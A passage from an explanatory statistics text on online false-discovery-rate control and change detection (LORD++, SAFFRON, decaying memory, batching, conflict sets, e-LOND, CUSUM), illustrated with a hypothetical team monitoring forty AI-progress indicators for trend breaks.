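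On a short stream, the ranking can reverse. Robertson and colleagues applied the rules to seven treatment comparisons from STAMPEDE, a long-running British prostate cancer trial that adds new treatments as they become available. They set the target at 5% and assumed at most 20 comparisons. Alpha-spending tested each at 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and flagged one treatment, with a p-value of 0.001. SAFFRON and Benjamini–Hochberg flagged that treatment and a second one with a p-value of 0.006. LORD++, which holds back part of its budget until its first alarm, flagged none.

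A very long stream doesn't fully close the gap between LORD and Benjamini–Hochberg either. In *Sequential Multiple Testing*, Chen and Arias-Castro (2017) proved that a simple version of LORD, whose levels depend only on the time since the last alarm, becomes as powerful as Benjamini–Hochberg as the number of tests grows without limit. In their simulations, this version was still clearly less powerful at a billion tests. They attribute part of the lag to the weights they used.

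Robertson and colleagues ran these comparisons with onlineFDR, a free package for the statistical language R, available through Bioconductor. It contains LORD++, SAFFRON, ADDIS and most of their extensions, and a companion web app lets people try the rules without programming. A team should record both the name and the version of the rule it uses. Another package, online-fdr, implements generalized alpha-investing with update rules in the style of SAFFRON, according to its *GAI* documentation page, so its results can differ from those of Foster and Stine's original.

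### The order of tests within a month

Unlike Benjamini–Hochberg, an online rule can give different results depending on the order of the series. The forty-series team gets all forty readings at the end of each month, so it must choose an order for them if it uses LORD++.

In the example month from the discussion of Benjamini–Hochberg, the seven smallest p-values ran from 0.0004 to 0.034 and the other 33 were above 0.10. Suppose this is the team's first month and the team uses LORD++ with the settings from the worked example. If the seven small p-values come first, from smallest to largest, all seven raise alarms, because each alarm allows a looser test of the next series. If they come last, none does, because the significance level has fallen to 0.00004 by the 34th test. Even the p-value of 0.0004 can raise the first alarm only if it is among the first ten tested.

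The team therefore must not choose the order after seeing the readings. If it sorts the forty p-values from smallest to largest before applying LORD++, it tests the smallest one first, at a level of 0.025. When nothing has changed and the series are independent, that p-value is at or below 0.025 with probability 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or 64%, even though the rule was supposed to keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 10%. Starting with the series whose chart looks most interesting this month is a less obvious version of the same mistake.

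Any order is safe if it doesn't depend on the new readings. For the prostate cancer trial, Robertson and colleagues used alphabetical order for treatments whose results arrived together. The team could also draw a random order before the readings arrive, or use earlier months' results to decide which series to test first.

Running the most promising tests first can find more breaks than running them in an arbitrary order. Javanmard and Montanari ran LORD on 3,000 simulated tests, using a separate, noisy measurement of each effect only to set the order. When real effects were rare, this raised power by up to 20%, and by up to 30% with a more precise measurement. With the more precise measurement, LORD beat an improved version of Benjamini–Hochberg as long as no more than about a quarter of the effects were real. When real effects were common, the order mattered little. Robertson and colleagues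 cite simulations of medical trials in which running the most promising tests last lowered power.

It makes sense to place AI indicators that tend to break together next to each other in the testing order. With the weights of the worked example, the ten tests after an alarm receive 91% of the error budget it adds. If an alarm on chip sales makes a break in training compute more likely, training compute should be among those ten. This helps only if the two series share real breaks. If they also share noise, a false alarm on one makes a false alarm on the other more likely, at the time when the test level is highest.

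A team that cares most about a few series can instead give them larger weights. Ramdas and colleagues allow this if the team accounts for the weights in its error budget and sets them before it sees the readings. In the simplest case, a test at twice the usual level uses twice as much of the budget, leaving less for later tests.

When indicators come out on different days, the team can safely test them in order of release if the publication dates are fixed in advance, as they are for the Census survey. This is riskier for benchmark scores because developers may rush out record scores and delay disappointing ones. The strongest readings would then tend to arrive first each month, and testing in order of arrival would partly repeat the mistake of sorting by p-value. The team can avoid this by holding all scores until the end of the month and testing them in an order it wrote down beforehand.

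## Keeping test levels usable when real breaks are rare

LORD++ raises the levels of later tests after each alarm. Robertson and colleagues note that these levels don't have to approach zero as long as alarms keep coming. On a dashboard with two real breaks a year, most months bring no alarm, and the levels fall until the rule can hardly detect anything. A burst of alarms has the opposite effect, raising the levels so much that later tests become too loose.

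### Running out of budget

Suppose the forty-series team uses LORD++ with a target of 10% and an initial wealth of 0.05, and raises no alarm in its first year. The table shows the test levels under the weights 1/(t(t + 1)) and under the slower-falling weights that Javanmard and Montanari proposed. The last column shows the level when the same 0.05 is split evenly over 480 tests, as in a Bonferroni correction.

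| Test | Weights 1/(t(t + 1)) | Slower weights | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 40 (end of month 1) | 0.00003 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| 240 (end of month 6) | 0.0000009 | 0.000008 | 0.0001 |
| 480 (end of month 12) | 0.0000002 | 0.000004 | 0.0001 |

If a test at the 5% level would catch a break 80% of the time, the first rule has less than a 1% chance of catching the same break at the end of the year. The slower weights raise that chance to 3.5%, and the even split raises it to 14%.

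Ramdas and colleagues call this *alpha-death*, though it isn't strictly permanent. In the first column, a reading more than about 5.2 standard deviations from its forecast would still raise an alarm in December, and the next test would then run at level 0.025. But the rule misses breaks of ordinary size, and a missed break adds nothing to the budget, so the budget keeps shrinking.

The slower weights give lower test levels for roughly the first two dozen tests and higher levels later in the year. Those early tests cover less than one month's readings for this team, so the trade is worth making.

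Weights that decay more slowly only delay the problem, though. Rebjock and colleagues add that spreading the budget as thinly as possible makes rare anomalies even harder to tell from ordinary readings that happen to be extreme.

An even split avoids the decline but uses up the budget by test 480. A team could start a new budget every January. Ramdas and colleagues mention resetting after a calendar year or a financial quarter. The limit then applies to each year separately. If no series ever changes, the chance of a false alarm is about 5% in any one year and 22% over five years.

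### Too much budget after a burst of alarms

Suppose a new kind of model lifts twenty benchmarks at once, and the first twenty tests under LORD++ all raise true alarms. The next forty tests are all of unchanged series. With the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), the first of these forty runs at a level of 0.095, and the forty levels add up to 0.32. The chance of at least one false alarm among them is 28%, compared with 5% for a team that has just started.

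The rule still meets its target, since one false alarm among 21 is about 5%. But a reader who looks at the latest month's alarms sees only false ones. Ramdas and colleagues call this *piggybacking*, because the later tests ride on the success of the earlier ones.

Slower weights release only about 0.15 in the next forty tests, but they leave a total budget of about 1.8 for later tests, compared with less than 0.4 under the faster weights. If no series changes again, 1.8 is enough for nearly two false alarms, spread over thousands of tests.

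Ramdas and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests in which most effects were real, followed by 1,000 in which few were. After the switch, the share of recent alarms that were false rose sharply under LORD++, although the rule limits that share over the whole stream.

### One lasting break, twelve alarms

A single series can cause piggybacking on a dashboard. If growth in chip sales changes permanently and the team keeps testing new readings against the old trend, the same break can count as a new discovery every month, each time adding to the error budget for later tests.

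Over a year, the first alarm adds 0.05 to the wealth and the eleven repeats add 0.10 each. The repeats total 1.1, or 22 times the initial wealth. If the rule uses that to test unchanged series, it should raise about one false alarm on average. The log then contains twelve true alarms and one false one, a false share of 8%, but one of the two series reported as broken hasn't changed.

Whether alarms repeat depends on the kind of break and how the team forecasts. If each forecast starts from the previous reading, a one-off jump throws off only one forecast, while a new growth rate throws off every later forecast in the same direction. If the team extends a fixed trend line instead, even a one-off jump leaves all later readings off the line.

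*e-GAI* searches for bubbles in monthly prices of the Nasdaq stock index. After the dot-com crash, volatility stayed above its pre-bubble level, and the online rules kept rejecting the null hypothesis. The rejections alone couldn't show when the bubble ended, so the researchers set that date from experience.

The remedy is to count the break only once. After the first alarm, the team takes the series out of the stream, estimates a new trend, and then resumes testing against the new trend. Online testing allows this because the choice of the next hypothesis may depend on earlier results. The new trend should be estimated from readings after the alarm, since the reading that triggered it was flagged for being extreme and would distort the estimate.

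After a reset, the team can't test the series until it has enough readings to estimate a new trend, and the first forecasts after that need wide error margins. If the alarm was false, the team has also replaced a long history with a short one.

### Forgetting old alarms

Both alpha-death and piggybacking arise because LORD++ never forgets. It treats an alarm from three years ago like one from last week, and budget spent three years ago is still gone. Ramdas and colleagues proposed a different error rate, the *decaying-memory FDR*, which multiplies the weight of every past alarm by a factor δ, slightly below one, at each new test:

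decaying-memory FDR = E[V_δ / max(R_δ, 1)].

R_δ is a weighted sum of the alarms so far, where an alarm from k tests ago has weight δᵏ. V_δ is the same sum over the false alarms only. Setting δ to 1 gives ordinary FDR.

Their rule for this error rate, mem-LORD++, discounts the budget from each alarm in the same way. In the simulation with 1,000 mostly real effects followed by 1,000 mostly absent ones, setting δ to 0.99 smoothed out much of the spike in false alarms but lowered power in the second half.

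The effect of the discount depends on the weights. At δ = 0.99, it removes only about 5% of the total test level that each discovery adds under the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), because most of that level goes to the next few tests. Under the more slowly decaying weights that Ramdas and colleagues used, it removes more than 80%. Lasting breaks should therefore still be counted only once, because under the faster weights the monthly repeats would add almost as much to later test levels as they would without the discount.

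Mem-LORD++ doesn't prevent alpha-death either. After the first alarm, the discount makes the test levels fall even faster. Ramdas and colleagues therefore let the rule stop testing when its wealth is nearly gone, wait until its old alarms carry almost no weight, and then restart. They tried this on a stream in which 1% of effects were real. The rule eventually made new discoveries with the pause, but ran out of wealth and made no more without it.

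The rule in that simulation restarted once R_δ fell below 0.1. After a single alarm, R_δ takes 230 tests to fall that far at δ = 0.99, which is nearly six months for the forty-series team. Rebjock and colleagues object that a paused rule misses even the most extreme readings, and that nobody has proved the error limit still holds after the restart.

### A level that never falls to zero

Rebjock and colleagues found a way to keep test levels from ever falling below a minimum. Their rule gives tests less weight as they age, so the error budget those tests used can become available again.

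Suppose every test runs at the same level c and no alarm occurs. The discounted sum of the levels is c + cδ + cδ² + …, which never exceeds c/(1 − δ). Rebjock and colleagues work mainly with a smoothed error rate, which adds a constant η to the discounted number of alarms in the denominator. The rule then has to keep the discounted sum at or below α × η, so the minimum level is

c = αη(1 − δ).

With a target of 10%, η = 1 and δ = 0.99, this minimum is 0.001. But smoothing weakens the guarantee, because a single fresh false alarm counts as a false share of 1/(1 + η), or 50%, instead of 100%. For the unsmoothed decaying-memory FDR, the minimum is w₀(1 − δ), where w₀ is the initial wealth. With w₀ = 0.05 and the same δ, that is 0.0005.

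The unsmoothed minimum equals a Bonferroni correction that splits the initial wealth over a window of 1/(1 − δ) tests, here 100. By choosing δ, the team therefore decides how many tests to correct for at any time.

The next table shows the effect on the forty-series team, using the unsmoothed version. The fourth column refers to the same break as before, which a test at the 5% level would catch 80% of the time.

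| δ | Half the weight is gone after | Minimum level | Chance of catching the break | False alarms a year if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 tests (1.7 months) | 0.0005 | 25% | 0.24 |
| 0.995 | 138 tests (3.5 months) | 0.00025 | 20% | 0.12 |
| 0.999 | 693 tests (17 months) | 0.00005 | 10% | 0.024 |

An alarm's weight decays with each test, so how long it lasts depends on how many tests the team runs each month. The team runs 40, so with δ at 0.99 an alarm loses half its weight in less than two months. If the dashboard grew to 80 series, that would take less than one month. For alarms to lose half their weight in a year at 40 tests a month, δ would need to be 0.5^(1/480), or about 0.9986.

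A short memory also permits many more errors over the long run. With two breaks a year, each visible in a single reading, testing at the minimum level for δ = 0.99 gives about 0.5 true alarms and 0.24 false ones a year. Roughly a third of all alarms would be false, although the target is 10%. For δ = 0.999, the figures are 0.21 and 0.024, or about a tenth. (These figures leave out the extra budget that alarms earn.)

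The rule still controls decaying-memory FDR at δ = 0.99, because this measure gives less weight to older mistakes. A lone false alarm from 69 tests ago counts as a false share of only 50%, and after another 69 tests as 25%. The team's readers may discount old false alarms more slowly. A constant minimum level also makes the average run length finite (at most 2,000 tests, or 50 months, for δ = 0.99), so the rule can't limit ordinary FDR at every stopping time.

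### What the experiments found

Rebjock and colleagues tested their rules on artificial streams in which anomalies made up from 0.01% to 90% of readings. For each share, they generated 100 streams of 20,000 readings. Ordinary readings came from a standard bell curve and anomalies from a wider one with the same center, which made many anomalies look ordinary. The target was 10% and δ was 0.99.

As anomalies became rarer, the power of LORD, SAFFRON and ADDIS quickly fell to zero. The versions of LORD and SAFFRON with a minimum test level still detected a substantial fraction of anomalies and controlled the decaying-memory FDR, but their precision, the share of alarms that are true, fell.

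At the lowest share of anomalies, a stream of 20,000 readings contains about two. With an initial wealth of 0.05, the minimum test level is 0.0005, and even if every test ran at that level, the rule would raise about ten false alarms. If it also caught both anomalies, more than 80% of its alarms would still be false.

At that point the rule behaves much like a test with a fixed level. Rebjock and colleagues found that the two offered a similar trade-off between precision and the share of anomalies detected. The advantage they see in their rules is that a user can set an error target in advance, without past anomalies to tune on, but they don't present the rules as more accurate than a fixed level. For a team with very rare breaks, the error target applies only to the decaying-memory measure.

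*Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired sensors, reports the same conflict between controlling the FDR and detecting anomalies. In its simulations, a fixed threshold exceeded the FDR target when anomalies were rare. A threshold that adapted to past alarms always met the target, but the fixed threshold could detect more anomalies when it exceeded the target.

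The second experiment by Rebjock and colleagues used the Server Machine Dataset, which contains computer server readings in which 4.16% of time points are anomalous. The standard and new rules did not match the target for ordinary FDR very precisely, but both came much closer for decaying-memory FDR. The new rules detected more anomalies than the standard ones when the target was strict and when the researchers compared rules at the same actual FDR.

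This is weak evidence for a dashboard of AI indicators, where breaks are about ten times rarer. The p-values were also crude, because they came from a bell curve fitted to recent readings, and each time point received the smallest p-value among its several measurements without a correction for picking it. That probably contributed to the mismatch with the target. Rebjock and colleagues warn that public datasets contain unrealistically many anomalies, and that memory decay isn't useful when anomalies are that common. They also left open how to choose δ and the weights, although they expect both to matter.

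### Newer alternatives

*e-GAI* adapts decaying memory to e-values in two rules, mem-e-LORD and mem-e-SAFFRON. In simulations with 10,000 and 20,000 readings, each dependent on the one before, both rules kept the decaying-memory FDR within its limit. They had more power than mem-LORD++ when effects were rare or weak.

However, mem-e-LORD has no minimum level. Its levels add up to at most α before the first alarm, so they still approach zero in a long quiet period. This is because it limits a stricter version of the error rate, which divides by the discounted number of alarms even when that number is below one. A lone false alarm then counts as a false share of 100%, however old it is. A rule with a constant minimum level can't limit this error rate, because it will eventually raise a false alarm.

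SAST, the method of Gang and colleagues, replaces p-values with an estimate of the probability that each reading is ordinary. It raises an alarm only if the average of these probabilities over all alarms stays at or below the target. With a 10% target, an alarm with a 2% probability of being false leaves room for a later one at 15%, because the two average 8.5%. A reading below 10% always meets this condition, so the rule never loses its ability to raise alarms. SAST also sets a ceiling based on recent readings to prevent piggybacking, in which strong alarms let doubtful ones through.

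*Online FDR Controlling procedures for statistical SIS Model* (2026), a paper on COVID-19 data, cites SAST as a response to both alpha-death and piggybacking. In simulations by Gang and colleagues, SAST was more powerful than LORD++, including when real effects came in clusters. But SAST has to estimate from the data how common real effects are and what they look like. Gang and colleagues started it with 500 earlier readings. For the forty-series team, 500 readings is just over a year of data with about two real breaks, far too few for a reliable estimate.

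A more promising idea for AI indicators is to keep one test open for each series and pool its readings, instead of treating every reading as a new test. In *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference*, Yao, Sun and Gang (2025) developed a method for companies that run many A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Each test stays open while evidence accumulates, and the company can choose a version, continue or give up. When one test concludes, all the other open tests can immediately use the budget it earns. Yao and colleagues report that their method has more power than existing online rules.

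Their method compares two versions whose difference stays fixed, so it would need changes to detect a break at an unknown date.

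## Indicators that move together, arrive in batches or overlap in time

LORD++ and SAFFRON limit FDR when the p-values are independent, but those from AI indicators often aren't. When a company releases a strong new model, evaluators run it on many benchmarks, and a dozen series can jump in the same month. If several releases happen to fall in one month, most benchmark series rise above trend together even though the yearly pace hasn't changed, so false alarms tend to arrive in groups.

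### As many false alarms, in fewer months

The table compares three invented dashboards in which none of the forty series has changed and the team tests every reading at the 5% level. In the middle one, each pair of series has a correlation of 0.5, the readings follow a bell curve, and the tests are one-sided.

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected false alarms a month | 2 | 2 | 2 |
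| Chance of at least one in a month | 87% | 44% | 5% |
| Average number in a month that has any | 2.3 | 4.6 | 40 |
| Chance of ten or more in a month | 0.002% | 6% | 5% |

With identical series, the team sees no false alarms in nineteen months out of twenty and forty in the other one.

Several simultaneous alarms are weaker confirmation of a real change when the indicators are correlated. If two unchanged series are independent, a false alarm on one leaves the chance of a false alarm on the other at 5%. At a correlation of 0.5 that chance is 24%, and for identical series it is 100%, so the second alarm adds no evidence. Chance alone would produce ten alarms in one month about once every 17 months on the correlated dashboard, compared with about once every 50,000 months on the independent one.

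The team should therefore ask whether one event could have caused all the alarms. Ten benchmarks that rose because of one model are closer to one observation than to ten. An alarm on chip sales or the Census survey would add more evidence, because those figures come from other sources. The team could also test the benchmarks as a group and raise a single alarm.

FDR barely reflects this clustering, because a month with forty false alarms counts the same as a month with one if neither has any true alarms. For the forty identical series, monthly FDR is only 5%, but marginal FDR, the average number of false alarms divided by the average number of all alarms, is 68%. This difference matters to a team that has to investigate every alarm. Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, found a similar gap in simulations of 1,000 tests with correlations of 0.5 in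 either direction. The Benjamini–Yekutieli rule kept FDR below its 5% target, while marginal FDR reached 45%.

### What holds under each kind of dependence

Robertson and colleagues rank three applications from easy to hard. Website experiments are roughly independent, drug trials that share a control group are positively dependent, and tests on a public database can depend on each other in unknown ways. A dashboard of AI indicators can include all three cases. The table lists what statisticians have proved for each.

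| Dependence between p-values | Rule | Limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | LORD++, SAFFRON | FDR | None |
| Positive within a month, none between months | LORD, SAFFRON with levels set before each month | FDR | Alarms add to the budget only from the next month |
| Any kind within a known window, none beyond it | LORD, SAFFRON with conflict sets | Marginal FDR | Alarms add to the budget only after the window |
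| Positive throughout | LOND | FDR | Each alarm's payout is spread over all later tests |
| Any kind | LOND with a divisor | FDR | Levels are 6.8 times lower after 480 tests |
| Any kind, with e-values | e-LOND | SupFDR | Alarms need very large e-values |

"Positive" refers to the condition under which Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate within its limit. For one-sided tests on readings that jointly follow a bell curve, the condition holds if no unchanged series is negatively correlated with any other series. The market shares of two rival chipmakers would violate it, because one share tends to fall when the other rises.

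Ordinary LORD++ needs independent p-values, as an example with two identical series shows. Suppose the team tests them one after the other, and the first raises a false alarm. LORD++ then increases the level of the next test. Because the second p-value equals the first, the second test is certain to raise a false alarm too, yet the rule deducts only the test level, perhaps 0.03, from its budget.

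The remedy is to set each test's level using only results that are independent of that test. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (Fisher, 2022) shows that this requirement is hard to avoid. A continuous p-value that stays valid given the information used to set its test level must be either independent of that information or larger than it needs to be.

### Setting a month's levels in advance

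Fisher gives a simple version of LORD for tests that arrive in batches. Before the month's readings come in, the team gives every test in that month the same level:

level = π × (α × max(alarms so far, 1) − sum of all earlier levels) / number of tests this month.

Here π is the share of the available budget the team is willing to use in one month. With α at 10%, forty tests and π at 0.4, each test in the first month runs at level 0.001. The smallest p-values in the earlier example month were 0.0004 and 0.0011, so that month gives one alarm. The second month's level is 0.0006. The one alarm does not raise it, because the formula already allows for one. After three alarms, the level would have been 0.0026.

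Since all forty tests have the same level, the team no longer has to choose an order for them. But without further alarms, the levels still fall by 40% a month, reaching 0.000004 in the twelfth month. If π is 0.1, they start at 0.00025 and fall only to 0.00008 in the twelfth month. This slower decline better suits a dashboard with few breaks.

Fisher proves that this rule limits FDR if dependence within each month is positive and the months are independent. In simulations of 500 tests, grouped in blocks of up to 50 with correlations of 0.3 or 0.6, FDR stayed within the target in every setting. The proof also covers some reporting dates chosen from the data, such as the third alarm or the end of 24 months, whichever comes first. The proof requires that smaller p-values never reduce the total number of alarms, so it doesn't cover picking the date on which the log looks best.

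For AI indicators, the doubtful assumption is that different months are independent. When forecast errors persist for several quarters, as they do for chip performance, the team needs a window longer than a month.

### Benjamini–Hochberg inside each month

Setting one level in advance gives up the main strength of Benjamini–Hochberg (BH), which is using all forty p-values to determine which to reject. Running BH every month at the full 10% breaks the yearly limit, as shown earlier. In their paper on batching, Zrnic and colleagues use BH within each batch but adjust its target from one batch to the next.

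Their rule for p-values that are positively dependent within a month and independent between months is

BH target for month t = α × γₜ × (1 + earlier alarms / tests this month),

where the weights γₜ again add up to one, now over months instead of tests. With α at 10% and weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), the team runs BH at 5% in the first month. The example month then gives two alarms, and the second month's target is 1.75%. Without those two alarms it would have been 1.67%. Each alarm raises later targets by only a fortieth of their planned size, so on a dashboard with two breaks a year this rule does little more than divide 10% among the months.

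If all the p-values are independent, a more generous rule is available. It charges each month an amount

charge = the month's BH target × r / (r + alarms in all other months),

and keeps the sum of the charges at or below α. Here r is the largest number of alarms the month could have had if one of its p-values had been zero. In a month without alarms, r is usually 1.

Suppose the team plans to use half of its 10% in each of the first two months. In the first month, BH at 5% gives two alarms, so r is 3. No other month has alarms yet, so the charge is the full 5%. That leaves 5% for the second month. The rule raises this target to 5.25%, because the two earlier alarms guarantee that the charge will be at most 40/42 of the target. The second month brings no alarms, and its charge is 1.75%, a third of its target. The third month can then run at 3.4%, and if it also has no alarms, the fourth can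 run at 2.2%.

A quiet start is much worse. If neither of the first two months brings an alarm, each is charged 5%, the third month's target is zero, and the rule can never raise an alarm after that. Zrnic and colleagues used this half-and-half plan in their experiments for batches of 100 or more tests, and slower weights for batches of 10. The forty-series team needs the slower weights because it expects most months to be quiet.

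Batch rules also fit a monthly dashboard because the order of the series doesn't matter and each month's list of alarms has its own FDR limit, equal to that month's target. In simulations of 3,000 independent tests, batch BH had more power than LORD at every share of real effects, except in batches of 10 when real effects were rare.

Zrnic and colleagues also tried the rule on credit card data in which 492 of 284,807 transactions (0.17%) were fraudulent, a smaller share than the 0.4% of tests that involve a real break in the forty-series example. They trained a model on most of the transactions, tested the rest with a 10% target, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

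| Rule | Share of fraud found | FDR |
|---|---|---|
| Batch BH, batches of 10 | 24% | 12.6% |
| Batch BH, batches of 100 | 30% | 10.2% |
| Batch BH, batches of 1,000 | 26% | 8.2% |
| LORD | 23% | 8.2% |

Larger batches didn't always lead to more discoveries, and batches of 10 exceeded the target false discovery rate. The p-values came from a fitted model, so they may not have met the conditions of the proof. Each split had about 57,000 transactions to test, and the team monitoring forty series would need more than a century to run that many tests.

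### A test that runs from March to June

A test that pools several months of readings overlaps with other tests. Many such tests need their significance level set at the start, because it determines when they stop. In *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses*, Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan (2020) handle both overlap and dependence with a *conflict set*, the list of earlier tests whose results the team must ignore when it sets a new test's level. An earlier test is on the list if it is still running or if its p-value may depend on the new test's p-value.

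The team deducts a test's level from the budget when the test starts, but an alarm adds to the budget only after the test has left the conflict set. In effect, the team assumes that every test in the conflict set will end without an alarm.

This invented example uses LORD++ with a false discovery rate target of 10%, an initial wealth of 0.05 and weights of 1/(t(t + 1)). The p-values are independent, so a new test conflicts only with tests that are still running when it starts.

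1. In March, the team starts test A at level 0.025. It will run until the end of June, but the team deducts its level now.
2. In April, test B starts at 0.0083. Test A is in its conflict set. Test B ends within the month and raises an alarm.
3. In May, test C starts. Test A is still running, but B's alarm now counts, so C runs at 0.0292. It raises no alarm.
4. In June, test D starts at 0.0108, with A still in its conflict set. It raises no alarm either. At the end of June, A finishes with an alarm.
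5. In July, the conflict set is empty. Test E runs at 0.0558, because A's alarm has just added 0.10 to the budget. Had A ended without an alarm, E would have run at 0.0058.

Dependence between tests has the same effect. If B and C used some of the same data, B would be in C's conflict set even though the team already knew B's result. Test C would then run at a significance level of 0.0042 instead of 0.0292.

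Applying LORD only to finished tests, and ignoring those still running, can push FDR above its target. If forty tests started together under this shortcut, each would run at 0.025, and the team could expect one false alarm when nothing had changed. Zrnic and colleagues simulated the shortcut with a 5% target and tests that overlapped with about 150 others on average. FDR exceeded the target unless at least 40% of the tests had a real effect.

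Conflict sets limit marginal FDR under any dependence inside the window. If tests overlap in time but have independent p-values, conflict sets also limit FDR itself. The longer the window, the longer it takes for an alarm to add to the budget. If forecast errors on AI series persist for a quarter, an alarm on the forty-series dashboard adds nothing to the budget for about 120 tests. If every test conflicts with every later one, alarms never add to the budget, and the rule becomes alpha-spending.

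If a p-value fails to raise an alarm, the condition behind the marginal FDR result also allows the team to test the same p-value again when the test level is higher, provided the other p-values are independent of it. For example, a p-value of 0.02 in January could raise an alarm in March, after other alarms have added to the budget. The second attempt counts as another test and uses up budget.

### LOND and e-LOND

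Nobody can be sure how long dependence between AI indicators lasts, which makes rules without a window attractive. The oldest is LOND ("levels based on number of discoveries"), from Javanmard and Montanari. It sets

level of test t = α × γₜ × (alarms so far + 1).

After an alarm, LORD raises test levels mainly for the tests that come right after it, while LOND raises all later levels by the same multiple of their planned size. After nine alarms, LOND runs every later test at ten times its planned level. Zrnic and colleagues proved that a slightly stricter version of LOND, which multiplies by the number of alarms so far (or by one if there are none), limits FDR under positive dependence without any correction.

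For any other dependence, LOND needs the Benjamini–Yekutieli divisor, which is recomputed at each test from the number of tests so far and is about 6.8 by test 480. On data from 12,600 genes in 102 men, some with prostate cancer, Javanmard and Montanari found that LOND with the divisor flagged 203 genes at a 5% target. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure flagged 459, including all 203.

The divisor makes LOND a poor choice for a dashboard with few breaks. Alpha-spending also tolerates any dependence, and its limit is stricter. At test 480, LOND with the divisor has a higher significance level than alpha-spending with the same weights only if it has already raised at least six alarms. The forty-series team has two breaks a year, so it is better off with alpha-spending.

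The e-value version, e-LOND, doesn't need the divisor. It computes levels with the LOND formula and raises an alarm when the e-value is at least one divided by the level. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the log has R alarms at some date, and one of them, from test i, is false. When the team ran test i, the number of alarms so far plus one was at most R. The e-value of test i was therefore at least 1/(α × γᵢ × R), which means that

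1/R ≤ α × γᵢ × (e-value of test i).

As in the proof for e-BH, adding up these bounds shows that the false share is at most α times a weighted sum of the unchanged series' e-values. The expected value of that sum is at most one. The same bound holds at all dates simultaneously, so e-LOND keeps SupFDR, the expected value of the highest false share reached at any date, at or below α.

The thresholds are high, however. If the forty-series team divides its weights evenly over 480 tests, the first alarm needs an e-value of 4,800, and the third needs 1,600. A single monthly reading will rarely provide that much evidence.

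### Getting more from the same e-values

The proof of e-LOND leaves some slack because the budget reserves a share for every test as if its series were unchanged, although only unchanged series can produce false alarms. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) gives two versions of e-LOND that use this slack. Both raise every alarm that e-LOND raises, sometimes raise more, and still limit SupFDR under any dependence.

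One version lets earlier tests *donate* evidence they don't need. A test without an alarm can donate its whole e-value, up to a maximum of one. A test with an alarm can donate whatever exceeds its own threshold, again up to one. Let W be the sum of these donations, each multiplied by its test's weight. The new level is

α × γₜ × (alarms so far + 1) / (1 − α × (alarms so far + 1) × W),

and if the denominator falls to zero, any e-value raises an alarm.

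The other version uses *closure*, which checks every possible set of unchanged series. The team can raise a new alarm only if the false share would be acceptable for every set, given the evidence against that set. The gain comes from weighting each test by its position within the set being checked. When earlier tests have overwhelming evidence of a break, the sets that include them pass easily, and in the remaining sets the new test can get a weight meant for a much earlier one.

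Suppose the target false discovery rate is 10%, the weights are 1/(t(t + 1)), and the first test has an e-value of 50, above its threshold of 20. The second test then needs an e-value of 30 under e-LOND, 27 with donation, or 10 with closure. If the first e-value had been 0.5, the second test would need 60 under e-LOND and 58.5 with either donation or closure.

Donation therefore helps little in quiet periods. W can't exceed one, so with a 10% target donation raises the level by at most 11% before the first alarm and by at most 43% after two. For p-values, Xu and colleagues use the same divisor to improve LOND, but their formula rounds down to a whole number, so at a 10% target donation doesn't raise the level until there have been two alarms.

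Xu and colleagues simulated 200 tests with a 10% target. Neighboring readings had a correlation of 0.5, which halved with each further step, and readings with a real effect averaged 3 standard deviations above zero. Over 200 runs, closure and donation both found more real effects than e-LOND, and closure's lead over donation grew as real effects became more common. With 3,000 tests, closure took on the order of an hour to compute, while donation took milliseconds. Either is fast enough for a team that runs 480 tests a year.

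The ranking of the two was different on records of taxi demand in New York. E-LOND raised 8 alarms inside periods that annotators had marked as unusual, closure raised 10, and donation raised 16. Each alarm is for a single reading, so one event can produce several, and the annotations are incomplete. The e-values also came from densities estimated on the same data, and Xu and colleagues say a formal guarantee would need further assumptions. Donation doubled E-LOND's count, so it can make a difference on a real series, but these results don't show that the share of false alarms stayed within its limit.

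## Watching many series for lasting changes

A lasting break, such as a faster growth rate, adds a little evidence to every later reading. As the chip sales example showed, testing each reading separately discards most of that evidence. The loss is even larger on the forty-series dashboard. If the team splits a 10% error limit evenly across forty readings a month for 24 months, a break that raises every later reading in one series by one standard deviation has a 0.3% chance of triggering an alarm each month, so the average wait is about 25 years.

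Factory inspectors faced this problem in the 1920s, when, as Halme and Koivunen recount, Walter Shewhart introduced control charts that raise an alarm if the latest observation falls outside fixed limits. The charts are easy to use but can be very slow to detect small changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive observations instead.

### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

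A running product of e-values also accumulates evidence, but as shown earlier, its fixed starting date makes it slow to detect late breaks. CUSUM ("cumulative sum") and the Shiryaev–Roberts chart (SR) start a new product every month, in case the break begins that month. CUSUM keeps the largest of these products, and SR adds them all.

Neither chart has to store the separate products. Let L be this month's likelihood ratio, which for a break of one standard deviation is exp(s − ½), where s is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds its forecast. Both charts start at zero and follow a one-line rule:

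CUSUM = L × max(last month's CUSUM, 1)

SR = L × (last month's SR + 1)

The 1 in each formula is the new product. In the invented example below, growth speeds up after the second reading.

| Month | s | L | Product from month 1 | CUSUM | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 2.46 | 3.97 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.35 | 0.55 | 3.32 | 6.71 |
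| 5 | 1.7 | 3.32 | 1.82 | 11.0 | 25.6 |

By month 5, the product that began in month 1 is only 1.8 because the first two readings pulled it down. The CUSUM value of 11.0 is the product that began in month 3, when the break took effect. The SR value is the sum of the products for all five possible starts (1.8 + 5.0 + 11.0 + 4.5 + 3.3). No single reading has a one-sided p-value below 0.045.

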